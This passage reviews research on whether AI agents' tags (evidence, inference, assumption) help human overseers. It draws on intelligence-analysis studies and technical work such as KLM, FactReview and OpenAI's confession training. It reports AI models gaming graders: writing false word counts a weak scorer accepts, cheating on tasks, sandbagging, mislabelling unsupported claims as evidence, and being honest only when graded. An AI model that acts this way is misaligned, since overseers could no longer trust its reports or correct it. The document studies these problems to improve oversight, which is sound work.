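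Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, studied whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The team had described the experiment at greater length in a technical report of the same title (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004). They recruited 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and asked them what caused the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the powder bags too hard, a spark from static electricity, and sabotage by the gun captain. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three causes after each round. The evidence in the early rounds favored the ramming and sabotage theories, and the later evidence counted against them.

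The team measured bias as the correlation between participants' confidence in a theory after one round and how strongly they thought the next round's evidence supported it. Overall, ACH made little difference (the correlation was .28 with it and .36 without). The results were more interesting when the team split participants by experience.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence experience | .30 (5 people) | .18 (7 people) |
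| No intelligence experience | .19 (7 people) | .77 (5 people) |

ACH appears to have helped the novices a great deal but not the experienced analysts. If so, an overseer who is new to a field might gain more from labels than an expert would. But the .77 comes from only five people. The comparison is also weaker because ACH users rated each item as they read it, whereas the others rated all 60 at the end. Cheikes and colleagues looked for signs that the delay had changed the ratings and found none, though with so few people they could easily have missed them.

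Participants misread which way a relevant item pointed in only 14 of 984 ratings. Their bias was in how much weight they gave items they had understood correctly, so a label reading only "this counts against sabotage" would have repeated what they already knew. ACH did reduce bias on irrelevant items. When participants without ACH wrongly thought that an irrelevant item bore on a theory, they usually took it as support (61 of 78 times). Participants with ACH made at least as many of these mistakes, but the mistakes were split about evenly between support and opposition (53 of 101).

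Nobody knows for certain why the turret exploded, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy. Karvetski and Mandel faced a similar limit. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide, in six cases, whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case contained a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants whose reliability and credibility the police had graded. The participants first translated these words and grades into percentages. Karvetski and Mandel could then calculate the conclusion that followed from each person's own percentages and compare it with the one the person reached.

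ACH didn't bring people any closer to those conclusions. With or without it, participants favored the suspect type that was likelier by their own figures in about two-thirds of cases. The six cases were three pairs, identical except that the two possible answers were swapped, so judgments within a pair should have mirrored each other. With ACH, they were, if anything, slightly less consistent, differing by 22 points on average compared with 18 without it (*p* = .051).

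The most relevant finding for tags is that participants gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. If a participant considered an informant no better than a coin flip, the informant's claim should have had no effect on the matrix, but it shifted the ratings about 30% as far as a claim from a perfectly reliable source would have. Karvetski and Mandel did not collect such ratings from the control group, so ACH may not have caused this. Still, it suggests that listing a claim in its own row in a table of evidence can lead people to give it too much weight. Overseers could do the same with a claim tagged as evidence, even when they know that its source is poor.

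Repeated evidence may add to the problem. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found that ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated cues as independent, and that making the overlap more obvious increased this tendency. An agent's report can easily contain five claims drawn from one file, and tagging each one as evidence would make them look like five independent pieces of support.

In the third experiment, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH taught to the UK's intelligence community, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence about Iraqi weapons. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. The experiment had only 46 participants, mostly university staff and students, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

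### Changing the format

A disappointing result for ACH could come from the scoring rule, the matrix, or the idea of labelling evidence. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested the matrix separately. They gave 161 staff and students at a UK university 12 items of evidence on two hypotheses, with each item already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. One group saw the standard ACH layout, with hypotheses in columns. A second group saw the hypotheses in rows, and a third read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

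The researchers designed the first task so that anyone who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, and anyone who counted the evidence against would choose B. Overall, 56.5% chose A. Most people chose A with the standard ACH layout and with the paragraphs, but most chose B when the hypotheses were in rows. Dhami and colleagues suggest that rows are easier because people can read everything about one hypothesis in one pass. That explanation is uncertain, but the result matters for the design of tagged reports because swapping the table's rows and columns changed which hypothesis most people chose.

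Their second study used the ACH layout with 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on opposing evidence alone, as ACH recommends. Each item of evidence also had a credibility label (high, medium or low), and in two of the tasks a person who took the labels into account would choose A the first time and B the second. Of those who weighed both sides, 98% switched from A to B, compared with only three of the nine who relied on opposing evidence. This result does not support ACH's scoring rule, though nine people are too few for a firm conclusion.

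These credibility labels are the closest equivalent to oracle tags in the ACH literature, since the researchers assigned them and the participants only had to read them. Most participants responded to them. Across the three formats, between 75% and 78% of the university participants who chose A in the first task switched to B in the second, as did 83% of the Dutch group. So a simple three-level label on each item can change people's minds, at least when there are 12 items and people have no reason to distrust the labels.

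Dhami, Belton and Mandel describe Arg-ACH, another variation, which is closer to a tag rule because it prompts users to state their conclusions and the premises behind them. It also prompts them to answer critical questions about the argument. In a trial with 20 students, Arg-ACH users made their assumptions more explicit than users of plain ACH did, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. It is unclear whether their conclusions were more accurate.

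### The case for ACH

The studies of ACH available in 2017 were small, several had no proper control group, and almost none measured accuracy. A review that year by Stephen Coulthart still rated ACH as effective with a "highly credible evidence base", a verdict that Mandel and colleagues reject. Reports of individual studies also vary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) says that an early comparison by Robert Folker found a significant advantage for ACH. According to Cheikes and colleagues, ACH helped Folker's analysts solve one problem but not the other.

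*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by John Wilcox and David Mandel, covers seven articles on six experiments. Wilcox and Mandel conclude that ACH as a whole improves judgment little or not at all and may harm it, though parts of it might be useful. I would trust this over the 2017 verdict because the newer experiments are larger and better controlled.

However, Mandel is an author of four of the seven articles, so the case against ACH rests heavily on one group of researchers. Two studies independent of that group also found little benefit, Lehner's team among experienced analysts and Whitesmith overall.

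Supporters also object that the tasks were artificial. Real analysts don't get exact percentages, a complete list of hypotheses or a truth serum. Mandel and colleagues agree, but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. But the US government's handbook recommends ACH for large amounts of data, where a matrix might help because nobody can remember everything. Twelve cues on a sheet of paper don't strain memory much. The Iowa experiment had 60 items but no known answer, and the graffiti cases had three items each. A fair test of the handbook's claim would need a large, messy case with a known answer, and none of these experiments had one.

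A third defence is that ACH leaves a valuable record, whether or not it improves accuracy. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends it for controversial questions on which analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered. But nine of the 25 ACH users in the tribe experiment reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, and all but one scored the evidence inconsistently. Anyone who later used those matrices to learn why the analysts had reached their conclusions would often have been misled.

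The mismatches could still help a checker. If a matrix favors one tribe but the conclusion below it names another, the checker can see that something went wrong, which the conclusion alone would not show. A checker could likewise see a problem in a report where an agent tags its premises as assumptions but states its main finding without qualification. The ACH experiments did not test whether people notice such contradictions.

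The claim that ACH helps teams work together has even less evidence behind it. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found less bias among people who worked alone or in groups with mixed views. But as Dhami, Belton and Mandel point out, every group used a version of ACH, so the study can't show what ACH contributed.

### Doing an analysis and checking one

In the experiments that tested the whole ACH method, the same people rated the evidence and drew the conclusion. They were not asked to find mistakes in a colleague's finished analysis. The experiments therefore provide no detection rate or false alarm rate, and their results could overstate or understate the benefit to overseers.

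The ACH experiments may understate how much an agent's labels would help overseers, because the analysts had to fill in the matrix themselves. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH draws analysts' attention away from the subject and towards the technique. When an agent labels its own claims, the overseer only has to read the labels. Any harm from the labelling would then reduce the quality of the agent's report, not the overseer's concentration.

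These experiments may also overstate how much labels would help overseers. ACH users became better judges of which cues mattered, probably because they had to compare every cue with every tribe themselves. An overseer who receives finished labels makes no such comparisons and may learn much less. The 2024 experiments are closer to the overseer's position because participants read labels someone else had assigned, but those labels were never wrong and the task was to choose a hypothesis. A direct test would give people a completed matrix with a few false ratings and count how many of these they caught and how many correct ones they rejected.

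## Studies of whether people apply intelligence writing standards consistently

A tag is informative to an overseer only if the agent and the overseer distinguish the categories in the same way. In the clinic report, the agent tagged "patients say they are not noticing the texts" as evidence, while a strict reader would have called it an inference. US intelligence agencies' rules in ICD 203 have included a similar distinction since 2007, but until 2018 nobody outside the agencies had published a test of whether people apply those rules consistently.

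The tests that followed asked people to grade whole reports, whereas a labeling rule requires a decision on every claim. They are still the best evidence available on whether readers agree about when a writer has separated information from assumptions and judgments.

### Three assumptions and a rating scale

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind the hope that ICD 203 improves analysis:

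1. Different people can apply the standards consistently.
2. Reports that score well on the standards are well reasoned.
3. Good reasoning leads to accurate judgments.

They tested the first two and left the third for later work. The other two are worth little unless the first holds, because a score that depends on who gave it is a poor measure of a report's reasoning.

The directive requires every agency to evaluate its own reports against the standards regularly. ODNI's evaluators have a 26-page rating scale for this. The scale is not public, but Tim van Gelder, whose research group used it, described it in 2019. For each standard, a rater chooses "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent" and adds comments. The standard on accurate judgments instead has the levels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to describe how an analyst states a judgment rather than whether it is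 right. Two raters discuss the report and agree on an evaluation, and a third person checks it.

### Two experiments with students

Marcoci and colleagues used a simplified version of this scale with eight of the nine standards. They left out the standard on changes from earlier judgments because there were no earlier reports. The reports were answers to reasoning puzzles that imitated intelligence problems but contained all the information needed to solve them.

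In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London rated 27 reports, with three students rating each report. They knew how to use marking schemes but had no background in intelligence, and they had about half an hour to study the scale. In the second, 36 other students rated the 13 reports that the first group had disagreed about most. These students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on ratings for a practice report.

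The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares how much raters disagree about the same report with how much scores vary between reports.

| | First report | Second report | Third report | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of varied quality | 8 and 10 | 16 and 14 | 20 and 22 | .95 |
| Reports of similar quality | 14 and 16 | 17 and 15 | 16 and 18 | 0 |

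For two raters, the ICC is (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + *W*), where *W* is the average variance of the two scores that each report receives, and *B* is twice the variance of the reports' average scores. *W* is 2 in both rows because the raters always differ by two points. *B* is 72 in the first row and 2 in the second. A low ICC can therefore mean that the raters disagree a lot, or that the reports were so similar that even a modest disagreement lowered the ICC. By a common convention, values below .40 are poor, .40 to .59 fair, .60 to .74 good, and anything higher excellent.

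| | Without practice | After 45 minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, all standards weighted equally | .29 | .61 |
| ICC, evidence and reasoning weighted more heavily | 0 | .49 |
| Average gap between two raters, out of 24 points | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Correlation with experts' ratings, equal weights | .29 | .61 |

(The ICCs after practice are for the ten reports that had three raters, because some students didn't turn up.)

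The low agreement in the first column counts against critics' claim that the standards are mere common sense. If they were, educated readers with half an hour to study them should have agreed much more. The scoring rule also made a large difference, since the same ratings produced an ICC of .29 or zero depending on how the researchers combined them.

The improvement with practice is encouraging but uncertain. With ten reports, the 95% confidence interval for the .61 runs from −.10 to .89, so the true agreement could be nil. Students who had practised together also rated the same report, so they may have agreed because they had just worked out a shared reading that another group wouldn't recognize. An agent and its overseer usually haven't had the chance to do this. The closer match with the experts suggests that the students learned more than their own group's conventions, although this correlation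 is based on only 13 reports.

The experts were members of the research team, who knew the puzzles well and had rated the reports from 0 to 100 without using the official scale. Their ratings agreed well (the ICC for three of them was .79). But the test of the second assumption compares the standards with the opinions of the researchers' own colleagues, and a different panel might value different things.

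### Averaging several raters

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested the first assumption more precisely. The 15 people hired as raters had experience marking essays, and all had or were studying for research degrees in the humanities. After two hours of training, each rated all 64 reports over four days.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | ICC |
|---|---|
| 1 | .37 |
| 2 | .50 |
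| 3 | .61 |
| 6 | .77 |
| 15 | .90 |

Averaging helps because one rater's harshness offsets another's leniency. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the standard formula gives the average of *n* raters a reliability of *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For three raters here, that is .64, close to the measured .61. The researchers recommend at least three raters, the number used in ODNI's procedure. But raters in that procedure discuss their ratings, and the experiment did not test whether discussion works better or worse than averaging.

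The first row matters most for an overseer, because people usually read an agent's report on their own. Averaging also can't correct a misreading that all the raters share. If 15 raters all mistake a confident paraphrase for evidence, their ratings will be wrong even though they agree almost perfectly.

When the researchers dropped the standard on visual information, which raters found hard to apply to these reports, the ICC for three raters rose from .61 to .76. This gain was nearly as large as the gain from doubling the number of raters. Merging or dropping a category that people can't apply reliably could improve a tag scheme in the same way.

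### Agreement on the third standard

The third standard, on distinguishing information from assumptions and judgments, is the closest to requiring AI agents to label claims as evidence, inference or assumption. In *Better Together*, the reliability of a single rater was poor to fair on every standard, including this one. The reliability of the ratings averaged across all 15 raters was excellent on every standard except visual information.

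The London experiments are less reassuring. Marcoci and colleagues attribute the better agreement after practice to the four standards on uncertainty, alternative explanations, implications and visual information. Those four don't include the third standard, which covers the distinction between evidence, inference and assumption that tags depend on. With so few reports this could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a short training session would get people to apply that distinction consistently.

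Raters in *Better Together* also criticized the scale. One said, "I felt it rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer had done it badly. Another noticed that reports scoring well on the third standard usually scored well on alternative explanations too, which suggests that raters had trouble distinguishing the two. Raters disliked having to give a report that explained a probability wrongly a lower mark than one that didn't explain it at all could get.

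None of these experiments had people tag individual claims. A study that did so would need a different statistic, because evidence, inference and assumption are categories and have no average. The usual choice is Cohen's kappa:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

However, high agreement would not be enough to show that the tags help overseers. In the 40-claim report, 95% of the tags were correct, yet they left the overseer worse off than random checking would have. Chance alone would produce about 47% agreement, given how often each tag occurs, so kappa is (.95 − .47) / (1 − .47), or about .91, which most researchers would consider high. A useful study would therefore report separately how often people and agents disagree about the claims that turn out to be wrong.

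### Rewarding the appearance of a distinction

Van Gelder's main example of what can go wrong with the official scale is the third standard. To judge whether a report properly separates its assumptions, a rater has to work out what the assumptions are, which is hard. A tired or bored rater may just check that the writer has separated some assumptions, and perhaps give more points for separating more of them, in which case the score measures the appearance of good practice.

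This objection applies even more strongly to AI agents, which can easily label every sentence. A clinic manager who sees seven neat labels may conclude the agent was careful.

Van Gelder's other criticisms concern the design of the scale:

- Some standards combine separate matters. A report may describe its sources meticulously and its methods not at all, yet it gets one rating for both.
- Others overlap. Arguing for the best explanation involves comparing it with alternatives, so the standards on logic and on alternatives partly measure the same thing.
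- The scale has no rule for an overall score. If a manager simply adds up the ratings, a report with terrible logic can still do well by being excellent at everything else.
- Novices need more guidance than 26 pages can give, while experts have to work through steps that they could safely skip.

The most useful criticism for oversight is that the scale makes raters confirm that every good quality is present, which van Gelder thinks may take as much work as writing the report. Raters could instead start from full marks and look for specific problems. An experienced rater can often find a serious flaw quickly and stop there. Tags suit this approach better because they can show raters where to start looking.

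### Confidence levels without shared criteria

Intelligence analysts often use another set of three labels, marking a judgment as having high, moderate or low confidence. The agencies have shared these words without sharing the criteria for them. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used such statements without explaining them, according to a 2019 note from the National Intelligence University that ODNI released in 2024.

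The 2007 version of ICD 203 told analysts to give a confidence level and explain its basis, but it did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on the same three words. Those agencies all gave the most weight to source quality, but some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the risk of deception. A reader who saw "moderate confidence" in reports from two agencies couldn't assume it meant the same thing in both.

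Senior readers were also confused when a sentence contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 a deputy director told analysts who prepared the most important products to put the two in separate statements, and the 2015 version of ICD 203 adopted this rule. The note finds that the confusion continued, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default for most products.

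Epistemic-status tags come with definitions, but agents could still fall into using one tag by default. That tag would probably be "inference", since it lets an agent avoid both citing a source and admitting that a claim lacks support. If an agent tagged nearly everything as inference, most of its tags would be defensible, but none would help the overseer decide what to check.

### From good reasoning to accurate judgments

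No published experiment has tested the third assumption using ICD 203. Marcoci and colleagues quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who say the agencies have placed a "massive institutional bet" on it. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the introduction of the standards, said that data on thousands of reports showed analysis was improving. But higher scores on the standards would show only that analysts were following them more closely.

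The nearest evidence comes from a study that did not use the standards. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, collected 279 written arguments for answers to 17 problems with known solutions. They showed people two arguments about the same problem and asked which team had justified its answer better. When one answer was more accurate, 218 online workers chose the argument for it 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Six specialists in logic and reasoning, who saw nine of the problems, did so 74% of the time.

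So better arguments tend to accompany better answers, at least when people can compare two of them. However, the raters also saw the problem and could sometimes have solved it themselves. On a visual pattern puzzle, the online workers chose the more accurate side 98% of the time, probably more because they spotted the right answer than because they judged the prose well. On a probability problem that only 7% of teams had solved, the specialists chose the more accurate side just 44% of the time. This is worrying for oversight because an overseer most needs help when the right answer isn't obvious.

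An argument's length was also a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Across the nine problems that both groups rated, word count had a correlation of .27 with accuracy, compared with .34 for the online workers' choices and .41 for the specialists'. Language models can write long arguments for wrong answers as easily as for right ones, so length is unlikely to indicate whether their reports are accurate.

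### AI and the third standard

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst then at Harvard's Belfer Center, asked whether an AI tool could meet the third standard. McMahon wanted the tool to cite documents that analysts could open, quote those documents exactly, and separate description from interpretation. In one example, a surveillance team sees a suspect drive through stop lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and pull over. A summary saying that the suspect drove "evasively" adds an interpretation that the team did not report.

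The example also shows how easy it is to confuse assumptions with judgments. Under the heading of assumptions, McMahon discusses the idea that such driving suggests an attempt to avoid surveillance. Yet the tool would reach that idea by combining the observed driving with a cited description of how people avoid surveillance, which fits ICD 203's definition of a judgment at least as well. If a senior analyst writing about this standard can classify a claim in a debatable way, agents and overseers will sometimes do the same.

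McMahon set out criteria for a test but reported no results, and models have improved a lot since. The agencies have since published rules and plans, but apparently no measurements. In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard on citing public and commercial information, which Federal News Network reports also covers AI-generated material. The standard should help readers see that a claim came from a model, but not what supports the claim.

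A June 2026 proposal by Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University, published in a CIA journal, has the same gap. Pfaff writes that current frameworks do not establish how to validate judgments that come from machines, and wants reports to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts. If an agent wrote the entire report, its overseer would learn nothing from a label that separates AI contributions from human ones.

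A proper test may exist but not be public. In *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, announced nearly four years of work on software that comments on the evidence and reasoning in analysts' drafts, with an independent team to evaluate it. No results appear to be public. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* says that how to verify that models meet ICD 203 still needs research. The civilian literature has a similar gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, finds that most papers on the subject stop at drafting a report, without verifying it.

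In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would compare analysts' drafts with the tradecraft standards. To test how well such a tool does this, the CIA needs to compare its ratings with human ones, but one trained person's ratings had a reliability of only .37 in *Better Together*. The comparison should use the average of at least three people's ratings and report results for the third standard separately.

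## Technical tests of ways to make a model tag its claims

To get an agent's claims tagged, a developer can ask for tags in the agent's instructions, use a report format that rejects an evidence tag without a pointer to the evidence, have a separate program assign the tags, or train the model to report honestly on its own work. A careful developer would probably use several of these methods together.

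### Asking for tags in the prompt

The simplest method is to define the three labels in the agent's instructions and tell it to tag every claim. The model writes each tag along with the claim, and nothing checks the tag. The tag will be wrong if the model misapplies a definition or treats something it never looked up as known.

Nobody seems to have measured how accurately agents tag their own claims when given only a prompt. The nearest evidence is in *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks claims in scientific papers and marks each one supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. Normally a program assigns the status by fixed rules. In one test, the researchers had a language model assign it instead, giving the model the complete rules, the same evidence and the same judgments about that evidence. The share of flawed or questionable claims marked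 "supported" rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

The model had nothing left to investigate and only had to apply the rules, so clear definitions in a prompt are not enough. It also marked more of the sound claims as supported (80.9% against 77.6%), which suggests that it applied the rules too generously. Errors in that direction are the harmful ones, as in the 40-claim example.

### Requiring a pointer

In a stricter method, the agent submits its report as structured data, with separate fields for each claim, its tag and its pointer. A program rejects the report if any claim tagged as evidence has no pointer or points to something that doesn't exist, and the agent has to try again.

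This stops the crudest false tags. The clinic's agent could not have tagged "bookings were steady" as evidence without naming a source. But it could have named the booking system, and the report would have passed because that system exists and holds the relevant data. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* cites work by Onweller and colleagues, who found that research agents' links usually worked and were on topic, but their claims matched the linked sources much less often. Accuracy fell further as the agents made more tool calls.

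Developers can make the check more demanding. When FactReview extracts a claim from a paper, it confirms that the quoted passage appears there. When it runs a paper's code, it counts the result as evidence for a claim only if the run used the same data, metric and model as the claim. Under a similar rule, a figure from the clinic's booking system would count as evidence only if it covered all bookings for both months. Somebody has to decide in advance what must match, which is easier for experiments than for most office work.

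A pointer can also lead to text that the model never read. Retrieval software often selects passages and then trims them to fit the model's input limit. For 221 questions in one KLM test, the software selected a passage containing the answer, but trimming removed the answer in 118 cases before the text reached the model. A log of the selected passages would not have revealed these losses. The developers fixed the trimming, and the new version kept every answer.

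### Computing the tag from measurements

In KLM, a program chooses the label instead of the model. It scores several properties of an answer, then applies the first rule in the list below that fits.

| Order | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculative | Evidence below 0.05 |
| 2 | Contested | Coherence below 0.40 and evidence at least 0.20 |
| 3 | Outdated | Freshness below 0.30 |
| 4 | Stable | Grounded confidence at least 0.65, evidence at least 0.60, coherence at least 0.72 and attributed mass at least 0.65 |
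| 5 | Probable | Evidence at least 0.35 and declared confidence at least 0.45, or grounded confidence at least 0.55 |
| 6 | Uncertain | Anything else |

Declared confidence is the model's own figure, while the program calculates grounded confidence from recorded components. Attributed mass is presumably the share of the answer that the program can trace to known sources.

An answer that scores 0.70 each for evidence, grounded confidence and attributed mass, 0.80 for coherence and 0.90 for freshness is labelled "stable". If coherence drops to 0.35, the label becomes "contested". If the evidence score is 0.04, the answer is "speculative" however confident the model is. "Speculative" is the closest label to an assumption tag, but the scheme grades the strength of support and has no label for a conclusion the model drew itself.

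KLM also requires the program to record an unknown score as unknown, with a reason, and to skip any condition that needs that score. If the program failed to measure the evidence and wrote 0 instead, the answer would be labelled "speculative", and an overseer could not tell a missing measurement from missing support.

If nobody knows how old a source is, the program skips the "outdated" condition and may then label the answer "stable". The detailed record would show that the source's age is unknown, but an overseer who reads only the label would miss this.

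The company behind KLM has struggled to follow its own rule. A record that its live system produced in August 2026 had four unexplained blank fields. The record passed one of six checks and failed three, and the checking software could not run the other two. A record from September had nine unexplained blank fields.

### A support score that ran backwards

Computed labels are only as reliable as the scores they are based on. KLM's developers tested a score that used the words shared by a claim and a source to estimate how well the source supports the claim. They used AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the score separated claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't address.

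If every silent case is paired with every contradicted case, the AUC here is the share of pairs in which the silent case has the higher score, with ties counting as half. For example, if two silent cases score 0.5 and 0.3 and two contradicted cases score 0.4 and 0.2, the silent case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC would be 1 if every silent case scored higher than every contradicted case, and about 0.5 if the scores were random.

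The developers had 12 silent and 64 contradicted cases, which make 768 pairs with one case of each kind. They had set a minimum AUC of 0.65, which means putting about 500 pairs in the right order. The score's AUC was 0.008, or about six pairs. A second version of the score did equally badly.

An AUC this low means the score ranked the cases almost perfectly in the wrong order. A false claim often repeats its source nearly word for word. "The clinic replaced its reminder calls with text messages on 1 October" shares almost every word with a memo that gives the date as 1 September, while a memo about parking shares almost none. Reversing the score would not fix it, because true claims also share words with their sources. Contradicted claims averaged 0.89 and supported claims 0.78, so an overseer using the score would have trusted the false claims more. The developers built these cases to be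 difficult, and the gap might be smaller in ordinary reports.

They also wrote a program that looks for conflicting numbers, dates, names and negations. On a separate set of constructed claims, it caught 52 of 59 contradictions (88%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported claims (12%). It did much worse on answers from the live system, where the main version flagged 33 of 59 answers containing invented material (56%) and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 clean ones (34%). This result missed the developers' target.

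As of late October 2026, KLM records still showed the word-overlap score with the status "measured", although the score no longer affected the label. The status is accurate because a program did measure the overlap, but an overseer could easily think it means that someone measured the support.

### A model judges and a program decides

FactReview divides the work differently, using a language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim, since that requires understanding the text. A program then counts the model's judgments and assigns the claim's status, so the model can't deviate from the rules at the last step.

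Suppose four checks apply to a claim: a literature search, an inspection of the code, a review of the experiment and a run of the code. On the lenient setting, the program can mark the claim "supported" if one check finds enough evidence. The moderate setting requires two-thirds of the checks, which rounds up to three, and the strict setting requires all four. On every setting, the program can't mark the claim "supported" while a contradiction is unresolved.

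Yue and colleagues compared FactReview with other AI reviewers on 300 papers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, received the same checking instructions as FactReview but worked in its own way.

| | Flawed or questionable claims marked "supported" | Sound claims marked "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| One call to a model | 29.6% | 76.8% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 81.7% |
| FactReview, lenient | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| FactReview, moderate | 6.8% | 77.6% |

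The lenient setting beat Codex on both measures, so FactReview's advantage doesn't come only from being stricter. Running code also exposes problems that reading alone can miss. One paper described a program that generates 3D city scenes from text. FactReview ran it with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and the program passed the same description to the renderer both times. The single model call had marked the paper's claim that text controls the scene as supported.

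The rules can't correct a wrong judgment about whether evidence is sufficient. The comparison may also favor FactReview somewhat, because its own software extracted the initial list of claims to be judged. Annotators then removed invalid claims and added missing ones.

In a small study, ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers. For each paper, different students worked alone, with a Codex report, and with a FactReview report. They found an average of 5.6 problems in 96 minutes alone, 7.1 in 34 minutes with Codex, and 9.4 in 25 minutes with FactReview. This is encouraging for oversight, but FactReview's reports described the problems outright, which helps far more than a tag does. The averages also count only the problems found, so they don't measure the false alarm rate.

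FactReview labels claims that somebody else wrote. An organization could have a second system tag an agent's report instead of relying on the agent's own tags. FactReview's model calls cost an average of $3.20 per paper, and the total was $14.40 for papers where an experiment ran successfully.

### Training a model to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) described a way to train self-reports without punishing admissions. It works as follows:

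1. The model answers a request, and the usual scoring system rewards the answer.
2. A new message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
3. A separate scoring model rewards the confession for honesty alone. This reward never affects the reward for the answer.

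A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. The deduction for an admission, in the sense used earlier for relabelling, is zero. The list of judgment calls is the part most like an assumption tag.

OpenAI's scoring model can be fooled, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually still the easiest way for a model to score well on its confession. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the scorer, cheating gives it a higher expected score. But once it has cheated, it can easily show how, and if the scorer accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing gives a higher expected score than trying to trick the scorer again.

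OpenAI tested this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the scorer was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the scorer increasingly accepted those sentences. The same scorer graded the confessions, but they still became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

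Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of responses on average. OpenAI defines this as a share of all responses, including those that followed instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in a fifth of its responses, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When nothing had gone wrong, training made little difference, because the untrained model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. When something had gone wrong, the trained model was more likely to state that the bad behavior had made its answer fail to follow an instruction. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Most of the misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong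 answers but not why.

Almost all the failed confessions in OpenAI's original experiments came from confusion rather than deception, such as a model not realizing that it had made a mistake. This is reassuring, but it limits what trained tags can do. The clinic's agent would probably admit to skipping a check that it knew it should have made, but if it never thought about bookings, it would have nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues make a similar point about the fixed format, which is that a model may answer people's questions honestly and still leave out what they didn't know to ask about.

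### When rewards for honesty backfire

Training can also reward an agent too much for admitting assumptions. Suppose the agent earns *b* points for admitting an assumption and *r* points for an evidence claim that a checker accepts, and its searches for evidence succeed with probability *p*. Searching earns *p* × *r* points on average, so the agent scores higher by not searching whenever *b* is greater than *p* × *r*. Its tags would then be truthful, but its report would be full of assumptions the agent could have checked.

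Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this kind of trade-off on small models. In one set-up, a model earned a reward of *b* for answering "I don't know" to a school mathematics problem and *r* for a correct answer. It began with 70% of its answers correct, so the simple calculation predicts that it will keep answering as long as *b* is below 70% of *r*. Predictions of this kind held up well across seven set-ups involving mathematics, logic and code. The model kept answering in every run where the reward for "I don't know" was below the predicted threshold. It also kept answering in some runs where the reward was slightly above the threshold, because it got better at the task during training.

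In the code experiments, models received a reward of *b* for an unchecked claim that a program was correct, and *r* for calling it buggy and giving an input that made it fail. When the reward for finding bugs was too small, models learned to call every program correct. But when *p* × *r* was three times *b*, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who rewards one tag too much could cause similar overuse of that tag.

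Another risk is that a model is honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports experiments on OpenAI's o3 line of models, in which researchers gave versions of a model different beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A later model broke promises much less often, at a rate of 9%, when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A model that tags its claims well in a test may therefore not do so in work it thinks nobody will grade.

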